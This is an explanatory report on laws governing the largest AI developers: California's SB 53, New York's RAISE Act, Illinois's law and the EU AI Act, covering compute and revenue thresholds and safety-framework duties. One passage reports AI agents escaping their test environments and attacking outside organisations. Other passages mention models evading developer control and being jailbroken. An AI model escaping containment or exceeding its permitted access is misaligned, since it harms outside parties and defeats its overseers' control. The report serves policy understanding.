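# Safety frameworks, incident reporting and whistleblower protection for the largest AI developers

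## What the rules for the largest developers are and where they came from

Since 2024, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for companies that train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the European Union has imposed duties with a similar aim through its AI Act. Covered companies must publicly explain how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and must report serious incidents to a government office. California and Illinois also protect employees who raise concerns. The state requirements do not apply to developers of smaller models, which are mainly liable for harm they cause.

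The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually shortened to SB 53, requires some developers, for example, to publish on their websites how they protect the weights of their unreleased models from tampering and theft. This duty applies to a company that has trained one of these models and took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The company chooses its own security measures, but the law then requires it to follow them, so a company that publishes a strict policy and ignores it is in breach even if nobody steals anything.

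### Training, weights and compute

A language model predicts the next piece of text by turning the text it is given into numbers, then multiplying and adding them with billions of other numbers, called weights. The weights start as random values. During training, a computer runs the model on an enormous quantity of text, compares each prediction with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Developers don't program the model's abilities by hand, and they often learn what it can do only by testing it after training. Much of what the laws require concerns this testing.

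The finished weights are a file. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, and train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests, without the developer knowing. A safety framework (the published document in the example above) therefore has to cover the security of the weights as well as the model's behaviour.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training that the developer adds to an existing model. Ten thousand processors, each performing 10^15 operations a second and working in parallel without losses, would need a little under four months to reach that threshold. The model must also be a "foundation model", which means that its developer trained it on broad data, designed it for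 general output and can adapt it to many tasks. A foundation model above the threshold is a frontier model. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train one, and a large frontier developer if its revenue, with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the state duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". In SB 53 it means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. Handling covers development, storage, use and deployment, so the risk can arise before any customer has touched the model. The loss must be death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. In that same incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

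- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm involving a model together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share value does not count as loss of property, so it does not count toward the $1 billion damage threshold.

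The statute requires both a loss of a certain size and one of the specified kinds of conduct, though some summaries, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, present these as alternatives. A model that can give expert help with a nerve agent therefore poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense if the foreseeable toll is ten people. Thousands of small frauds by separate users don't count either, whatever their total, because the loss has to come from one incident. If a gang uses a model as a tool in a billion-dollar hack and directs every step, the cyberattack provision doesn't apply, because people are supervising. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) shows that the July 2025 draft was broader on the last two points. It included models that merely assist in a cyberattack, and it added up losses across a whole scheme or course of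 conduct. The draft was narrower on casualties, with a threshold of more than 100 people.

### Voluntary frameworks and the vetoed bill

The largest developers wrote their own safety rules before any legislature imposed them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company named abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help with biological weapons, and described the protections it would add once tests found them. Each could rewrite its framework at any time. By 2025 the California Legislature regarded such frameworks as established best practice among the major developers, but found that some companies' reporting was too uneven to protect the public.

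California's first attempt at a binding law was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a working way to shut the model down before training it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, and outside auditors would have checked the work. The bill would also have banned the release or use of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee the field.

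Several of the largest developers fought the bill. Critics objected to new liability for harm, the shutdown requirement and a rule that cloud computing firms identify their customers (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). The shutdown requirement was a particular problem for developers who let anyone download their model weights, because they cannot shut down copies running on other people's machines.

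Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the cost and computing power behind a model are a poor guide to its danger. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and a law aimed only at the biggest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. He did not dispute the need for a law, writing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that a California-only approach might well be justified if it rested on evidence.

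### The working group and SB 53

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to supply that evidence. Their group circulated a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and published the final version in June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group took no position on any bill. It recognised that rules based on thin evidence may prove useless or needlessly costly, but that waiting for better evidence may mean acting only after the damage is done. It therefore argued that policymakers should count modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harm that has already happened, and that policy should itself produce more evidence.

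The group called its approach "trust but verify". Under it, the state lets companies design their own safety practices, because they hold most of the technical knowledge, but requires them to disclose those practices. Independent checks then test the companies' claims. Bommasani and colleagues recommended protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, a reporting system for harmful events after release, and thresholds that the state could revise as the technology changed.

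Wiener's new bill, SB 53, began as a smaller measure on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he rebuilt it around the group's recommendations, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The law left out the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, duties before training, ban on unreasonably risky models and new agency. It includes whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but on outside assessment it only requires large frontier developers to describe their approach.

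Newsom's objection to size as a measure of danger applies to SB 53 almost as well as it did to SB 1047. SB 53 still classifies models by training compute, regardless of where they are used, and adds a revenue test for the heavier duties. But a wrong classification under SB 53 only requires some paperwork and disclosure from the company, while under SB 1047 it could have kept a harmless model off the market.

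The Legislature explained in its findings why it kept the law narrow. It wrote that the law should track the frontier of research and alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems, "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may be necessary then. So the Legislature accepted Newsom's point about small models but put off dealing with it. Waiting is defensible as long as the most dangerous abilities appear first in the most expensive models, but it becomes less so as the cost of a given ability falls.

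*Trust but Verify* (2026), by a Carnegie Endowment writing group that includes Ziosi, defends SB 53 mainly as a source of evidence for later policy and describes it as a first step that California will have to strengthen. This modest claim is probably right, because a company can publish everything the law requires and still release a dangerous model. The Legislature acknowledged this when it wrote that its aim was transparency and that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

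### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version that passed the legislature in 2025 forbade a developer to deploy a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and in March 2026 the state replaced its text. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops that ban and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, along with most of California's duties. It also adds an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. A large frontier developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts with that office and pay a share of the running costs before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

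Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. It also requires a yearly audit by an independent firm. Both the New York and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays its framework and audit duties by another year. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises technology companies, concludes that the three states have in practice set a national standard, because a developer is unlikely to build one model for Illinois and another for the rest of the country. Congress has not passed a similar law, although several bills are pending.

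The European Union had legislated first, with its AI Act of 2024. The act places extra duties on providers whose "general-purpose AI models", roughly the foundation models of the American laws, pose "systemic risk". Since August 2025 these providers have had to test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the models and the hardware they run on; and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Systemic risk is a much looser idea than catastrophic risk. It has no minimum number of deaths and includes large-scale effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

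California has begun to reconsider parts of the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked outside organisations, he ordered state agencies to study several of the bill's ideas, including the shutdown switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The agencies' November recommendations include state safety standards, compulsory independent testing, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills, CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported, but the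 recommendations are still proposals, and a new legislature and a new governor would have to enact the bills.

### The duties and who owes them

The table covers California's law, which is in force, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has substantially the same core duties, under its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It also has the audit and its own whistleblower rules.

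| Duty | Who owes it | California: to whom | New York: to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | The public, on the company's website | The public, on the company's website |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The public, on the company's website | The public, on the company's website |
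| Send summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Allow covered employees to report dangers, without retaliation | All frontier developers | Covered employees, who may go to the Attorney General or a federal authority | No such duty |
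| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large frontier developers | Covered employees | No such duty |
| File a statement of owners and contacts | Large frontier developers | No such duty | Office within the Department of Financial Services |

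## Deciding which developers are covered

A company's duties under the state laws depend on the kind of model it has trained, the compute that went into it, who supplied that compute, and the revenue of the company's group in the previous year. The California Legislature spread this test over several definitions in SB 53, and New York and Illinois use nearly the same ones. A company can work through them in four steps:

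1. Is the model a foundation model? A huge model trained only on protein sequences, to design proteins, is not one, even if it could help someone make a toxin.
2. Did its training take more than 10^26 operations? The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (more training on a smaller set of examples), reinforcement learning (training in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success) or other material modification by the developer.
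3. Did this developer itself use at least that much compute on the model, or does it intend to?
4. Did the developer and its affiliates together take in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year?

A company that answers yes to the first three questions is a frontier developer. If it also answers yes to the fourth, it is a large frontier developer.

The revenue can come from any business. A carmaker with $50 billion in sales would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controlling owner. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition, word for word. A technology giant's sales therefore count toward the total of a start-up it controls, but not toward that of one in which it holds only a minority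 stake without control. The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 takes on the heavier duties in January 2028.

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the compute figure mirrors the one in Executive Order 14110. President Joe Biden's 2023 order required developers of models above that threshold to report to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the states kept the number. The revenue figure changed during the drafting of SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis of the July 2025 version proposed $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the final law set it at $500 million.

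A developer's home state matters little. New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the California, New York and Illinois laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and New York's act bind only model developers, whereas California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have placed duties on cloud providers and auditors.

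### Estimating training compute

A developer can measure its compute by multiplying the number of processors by their running time and the speed they actually reached. Outsiders, and developers planning a run, usually start from the size of the model and of its training data. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the standard approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute. N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for each piece of text. D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model processes in training.

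The factor of six comes from the arithmetic for a single token. To make a prediction, the computer performs two operations per active weight, multiplying the weight by a number and adding the result to a running sum. It then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the formula should count only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3×10^24 operations. Using the total number of parameters would wrongly give 6×10^25, about 18 times as many.

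The formula omits the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in a text, which is a small share of the total for short texts but grows with their length. It also omits operations that the computer repeats to save memory. It fits reinforcement learning badly because the model must write many attempted answers, at about two operations per active weight for each token, before the developer trains on any of them.

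SB 53 includes reinforcement learning in the compute total but gives no method for counting it. It also doesn't specify whether a developer must count abandoned runs or the compute another model used to generate training text. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are more detailed and generally include compute used to generate synthetic training data. These questions matter only for a model near the threshold, where they could decide whether the model crosses it.

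### Three developers under the state laws

Developer A is an invented company with $2 billion in yearly revenue from AI services. It trains a model with 4×10^11 active parameters on 4×10^13 tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^13), or 9.6×10^25 operations, slightly under the threshold. A then adds 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.06×10^26 and makes the model a frontier model. A's revenue is high enough to make it a large frontier developer.

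When A acquired that status depends on its plans. If A planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it began training a frontier model on the first day of the first stage. If it decided on the extra training later, the safest reading is that its status changed when that training started. A should also check the formula's result against its processor logs, because an omission of a little over 4% would mean that the first stage alone exceeded the threshold.

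Suppose A also releases the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If 9.6×10^25 is the true figure, this earlier version is not a frontier model, and A can release it without a transparency report even though A is now a large frontier developer.

Developer B trains a foundation model with 1.5×10^26 operations but earns only $120 million a year, so it is a frontier developer but not a "large" one. It has to meet only the lighter duties, such as publishing the basic transparency report, and does not have to write a safety framework. Because money from investors does not count as revenue, B could raise and spend several billion dollars on ever larger models and stay in the lighter tier until its revenue passed the threshold.

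Developer C downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy, and fine-tunes it with 10^24 operations. If the original developer used 2×10^26 operations, C's version took 2.01×10^26 in total, and on a natural reading of the definition it is a frontier model. But SB 53 makes a company a frontier developer only for a model on which it "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold. C used one hundredth of the threshold, so it is not a frontier developer and has none of these duties.

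The clause protects thousands of small firms that adapt other companies' models, as the Legislature intended. But it also means that if C's fine-tuning removes the model's refusals to help with weapons, neither company has to publish a report on the altered version, because C is not a frontier developer and the original developer did not release that version. C is still responsible for harm under general law.

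A similar gap arises when a developer sells a finished model outright. The definition covers a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and a buyer has done neither. New York's original bill closed this gap by passing the duties on to anyone who acquired the model's full intellectual property rights, but the replacement dropped that provision.

### Other places to put the line

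The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A's model passes that point after about a tenth of its training tokens. The Act has no revenue test, so A and B have the same duties if they offer their models in the EU. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

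The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's capabilities, size and number of users, among other factors. This power, which no American state has, lets a regulator cover a dangerous but efficient model without waiting for a new law.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model, as C does, becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original trained with 2×10^26, C would have to use more than about 6.7×10^25. If C could not be expected to know the original figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model would be a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3×10^24. C is below both limits, so the EU rule does not cover it either, but the rule would cover a substantial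 retraining that the American laws do not.

New York first tried a threshold that combined compute with cost. Under the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and have a compute cost above $100 million. The developer would calculate that cost from the final training run alone, using the average published US price of cloud computing when training began. The act's duties applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

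If a rented processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, B's run takes about 104 million processor-hours and costs $208 million. B would therefore have owed the full set of duties despite its modest sales, unlike under a revenue test. But if the rental price fell below about 96 cents an hour, an identical run would cost less than $100 million, and the model would fall outside the bill.

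The same bill had a separate clause for knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one to give it similar abilities. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. But the duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on frontier models, so a newcomer that distilled a leading model for $6 million would not have been covered, even though its model counted as a frontier model.

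The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced this text, dropped the cost test and the distillation clause and adopted California's definitions instead. It kept an exemption for academic research but limited it to accredited colleges and universities in New York State, and added one for Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium.

Federal proposals vary more. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, keeps the 10^26 compute threshold but would count a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. B would stay in the lighter tier, while a laboratory with no sales would no longer be covered. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act has no fixed compute threshold. It would cover a model,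 or a system combining several models, based on what it can do, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes combining the EU's figure of 10^25 with a financial test. A company's yearly revenue from AI must exceed $500 million, or its yearly budget for AI research and development must exceed $1 billion. The revenue condition is narrower than California's because it excludes the carmaker's car sales. The budget condition addresses companies that rely on investors' money, such as B, which would be covered in the year its research budget passed $1 billion, whatever its sales.

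Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill based on these ideas. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) takes the coverage test from the June framework, so the bill may use a different test. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies the framework would cover as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta.

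| Test | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Outside |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Outside the systemic-risk duties |
| New York's original bill, at the prices assumed above | Large developer | Large developer | Outside |
| Great American AI Act draft | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Probably outside |
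| Anthropic's framework | Inside | Outside until it spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Probably outside |

C's status under the last two tests is uncertain because the available accounts do not make clear how those tests apply to a company that adds a little compute to someone else's large model.

### How many models pass the thresholds

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October 2025 that outside analysts already put a few models above the 10^26 threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates training compute from public information, put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5×10^26. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* wrongly states that no current foundation model meets the threshold and that it is several orders of magnitude above the current generation of training runs. Three orders of magnitude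 below the threshold is 10^23, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Brookings also counts five to eight companies under the law, which could not be right if none of them had trained a frontier model or started to.

The estimates are rough, since developers now seldom publish the size of their models or training data. California has no public list of the companies it regards as frontier developers. New York will have the first official list, because the office running its scheme must publish the names of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements.

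A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing becomes cheaper and budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 (90% intervals). They expected more new models to cross these thresholds each year than the year before.

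By June 2025, Epoch had identified just over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030 without naming the forecasters. The 2030 figure matches a projection Epoch published in 2025, which also put the number at about ten by 2026. If "a handful" is accurate, growth so far has been no faster than Epoch expected, though undisclosed models make the comparison weak.

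Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that rises with the largest training run to date. A law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would take in 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That would keep the regulator's workload stable, but a developer could not be sure whether it was covered without knowing how much compute its biggest competitor had used.

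The number of covered companies will probably grow more slowly than the number of covered models, because one developer often releases several. The revenue test also limits how many companies face the heavier duties. Even so, Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of "scope creep", in which a law for a few well-resourced companies gradually comes to cover many others.

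### For and against compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the best-known case for using training compute as a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts, so the rules can apply before the model exists. Outsiders can check the figure, for instance against a cloud provider's records. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and because compute is expensive, a threshold leaves out small companies.

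Heim and Koessler wanted a compute threshold to trigger notification and closer examination, with the model's precautions then based on tests. They did not treat compute as a measure of danger. SB 53 is similar in that crossing its threshold brings disclosure duties, while a large developer's own assessments determine its safeguards.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that compute thresholds were likely to fail because the relation between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and smaller models were repeatedly outperforming larger ones. Developers could also improve a finished model by using more compute for each answer, which a count of training operations does not include. Hooker recommended thresholds that adjust as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk.

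Much of the later evidence supports Hooker's technical points. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take an eighth as much, 1.25×10^25, two years later. A developer using that much compute would be far below the American threshold and barely above the European one.

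The Carnegie Endowment points out that DeepSeek's latest models in October 2025 fell below the 10^26 threshold, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that the law covers.

Compute can also be a poor guide to capability within a single company. Epoch concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company had put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. GPT-5 was still more capable. Under SB 53, a company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer, but its safety framework and transparency reports only have to cover frontier models. It could lawfully release a better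 model trained just below the compute threshold without covering it in either.

However, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured gain in efficiency depends on scale and shows up mainly in very large training runs. If so, developers with small budgets have benefited less than the eight-month figure implies. A compute threshold can give the government early notice of dangerous abilities as long as they appear first in expensive models, but it cannot contain those abilities once other developers can reproduce them cheaply.

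Testing for dangerous abilities directly would avoid the weaknesses of a proxy, but the developer would learn whether the law applied only after training and testing the model. Someone would also have to choose which models to test, and compute is the obvious basis for that choice. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic keeps a compute threshold for now but suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. When it endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, Anthropic called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but said it might miss some powerful models.

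### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that the law should cover companies based on their own characteristics, such as yearly spending on AI research and development. They suggested a threshold of about $1 billion. The rules would apply to a covered company's conduct as a whole, including its security, its internal use of models and its research.

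Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that a rule tied to one training run covers only part of the activity that creates risk. A developer may combine several models, alter them every few weeks, and use them internally for months before releasing anything. Engineers can also redesign a training run to stay under a compute threshold. They thought a company's total spending would remain a useful guide when training methods changed, and that a high spending threshold would protect start-ups more reliably than a compute threshold, which becomes cheaper to reach each year.

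The case of a company with a better model just below the threshold supports entity-based rules, which would cover that model automatically. They would also stop A from releasing the version of its model from before reinforcement learning without a report.

The objections mostly concern companies that such a rule would miss. California's working group warned against generic measures of company size in a report published the same month. A new firm with few employees can build a powerful model, while a large company from another industry may do very little with AI. A test based on AI spending would rightly exclude the large company, but it would also exclude the small firm. It would not cover B until B's research budget reached $1 billion, even though B has trained a model 50% above the threshold.

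Spending is also hard to define. A company has to decide whether AI research spending includes the salaries of its chip designers, or compute that serves paying customers while generating training data. Compute is ambiguous too, but counting operations depends less on accounting decisions. Brookings reports a worry that thresholds of either kind create a "regulatory cliff", with companies staying just below 10^26 operations or rearranging their business to avoid $500 million in revenue. The rule on affiliates makes it difficult to avoid the revenue threshold by moving business around within a group under common control. The clause on the developer's intended compute doesn't stop companies from staying just below the compute threshold, since a company that really plans to stop at 9.9×10^25 operations is outside the law.

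The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, was designed to avoid relying on any single indicator. The version filed with the California Attorney General's Office lists six: a valuation over $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending, more than $500 million in AI revenue, training compute above 10^26, and more than 500 AI staff. It also has a separate requirement about the capability of the company's systems. A list this long makes evasion harder, but it also makes the test slower to apply and gives lawyers more definitions to dispute.

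Compute and spending measure different things, and a legislature can use both. Commenting on the working group's draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) agreed with the group that models and their risks vary enough to merit different policies with different criteria for inclusion. SB 53 already applies this idea by requiring a safety framework only from companies with high revenue. A sensible next step would be to cover any company that meets either a compute or a spending threshold, and then apply the company's safety framework to all its most capable models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

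### The yearly review of definitions

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The Legislature replaced that power with a yearly report, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. In the report, first due by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department cannot change the definitions itself, so the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue will remain unless the Legislature amends them.

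The department must consider comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards, and must align with a federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. It must take account of the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. The other factors are practical:

- whether a company can tell before it trains or deploys a model that the law will apply;
- how simple the test is;
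- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

These three favour compute over capability, which a company can only establish by testing a finished model. They are less useful for choosing the number. The law requires the department to keep the definition on models "at the frontier", which is a reason to raise the 10^26 threshold as training runs grow. But if efficiency gains let developers reach dangerous abilities with less compute, a law meant to catch those abilities should have a lower threshold. The department will have to choose whether the threshold should track the largest developers or a fixed level of danger. Anthropic's combination of 10^25 with a high financial threshold is one way to avoid this choice, since the lower compute figure covers more models while the financial threshold excludes smaller companies.

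The California Department of Technology took comments through an online form until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. As of 7 August 2026, the state's register of agency reports showed no completed review (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and others still treated which companies to cover as one of the main decisions ahead for California.

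New York has a similar process that starts later. From January 2028, its office must report every year on incidents and developments, and may recommend changes to the law. The federal draft would have the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation review key definitions from the same month. The European Commission has more power than any of these bodies because it can amend the EU's compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

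California may also widen its rules separately from the yearly review. The Governor's November recommendations include state safety standards that would apply to all AI companies. If the Legislature enacted those standards unchanged, B would have to meet the same minimum standards as A, and C could come under the state's safety rules for the first time.

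## Writing and publishing a safety framework

California's SB 53 requires A, as a large frontier developer, to describe ten matters in its safety framework, but sets no standard for any of them. A decides which tests to run, what result counts as dangerous and what protections a dangerous model needs. If A breaks its own framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if the law did not otherwise require what it promised.

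A California State Assembly analysis called this "a very light-touch approach". The main argument for it is that any test written into a statute would soon be out of date. Anthropic had a similar problem with its voluntary policy and stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

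### The ten matters

For each matter, the table gives one sentence that would let an outsider check A's conduct and one that commits A to almost nothing.

| Matter | A specific commitment | An empty one |
|---|---|---|
| National, international and industry standards | We follow the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and list every departure from it. | Recognised standards inform our work. |
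| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | A model crosses our cyber threshold if it solves 15 of our 40 test problems. | We watch for dangerous capabilities. |
| Mitigations | Above that threshold, only customers whose identity we have checked can use the model for advanced cyber work. | We apply appropriate safeguards. |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | The chief risk officer signs a written decision before either one begins. | Safety is part of every decision. |
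| Assessment by third parties | An outside tester has the model for four weeks before release, with its refusals switched off. | We may consult outside experts. |
| Updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report | We review the framework every March and issue a new report if any danger score rises by a tenth. | We update our documents as needed. |
| Security of unreleased weights | Two employees must approve every copy. | We maintain industry-leading security. |
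| Critical safety incidents | The engineer on call can suspend the model and must start an investigation within an hour. | We respond promptly to incidents. |
| Internal governance | The head of safety reports every breach of the framework to the board each quarter. | Our leadership takes safety seriously. |
| Internal use | Employees' AI agents pass the same tests as released models, and we log everything they do. | We monitor internal use where appropriate. |

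California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each matter, and a company could argue that even the last column meets that requirement. New York's list is the same, but its law requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each one (New York State Senate, 2026). The law also lets the state's new office make rules requiring further publication. From January 2027, a company will find it harder to defend a one-line answer in New York than in California.

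### What companies have written

OpenAI's current California framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* published in May 2026, sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A model belongs in the middle cyber tier if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It belongs in the top tier if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. These descriptions are precise enough for an outsider to argue that OpenAI has put a model in the wrong tier.

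OpenAI is less definite about what happens next. It compares test results with scores set in advance but doesn't publish those scores, and it makes the final determination by "holistic judgment". It commits to applying "appropriate" safeguards without saying which ones go with which tier. Its rule on release is firmer. If the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, which OpenAI itself decides, it will not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce the risk.

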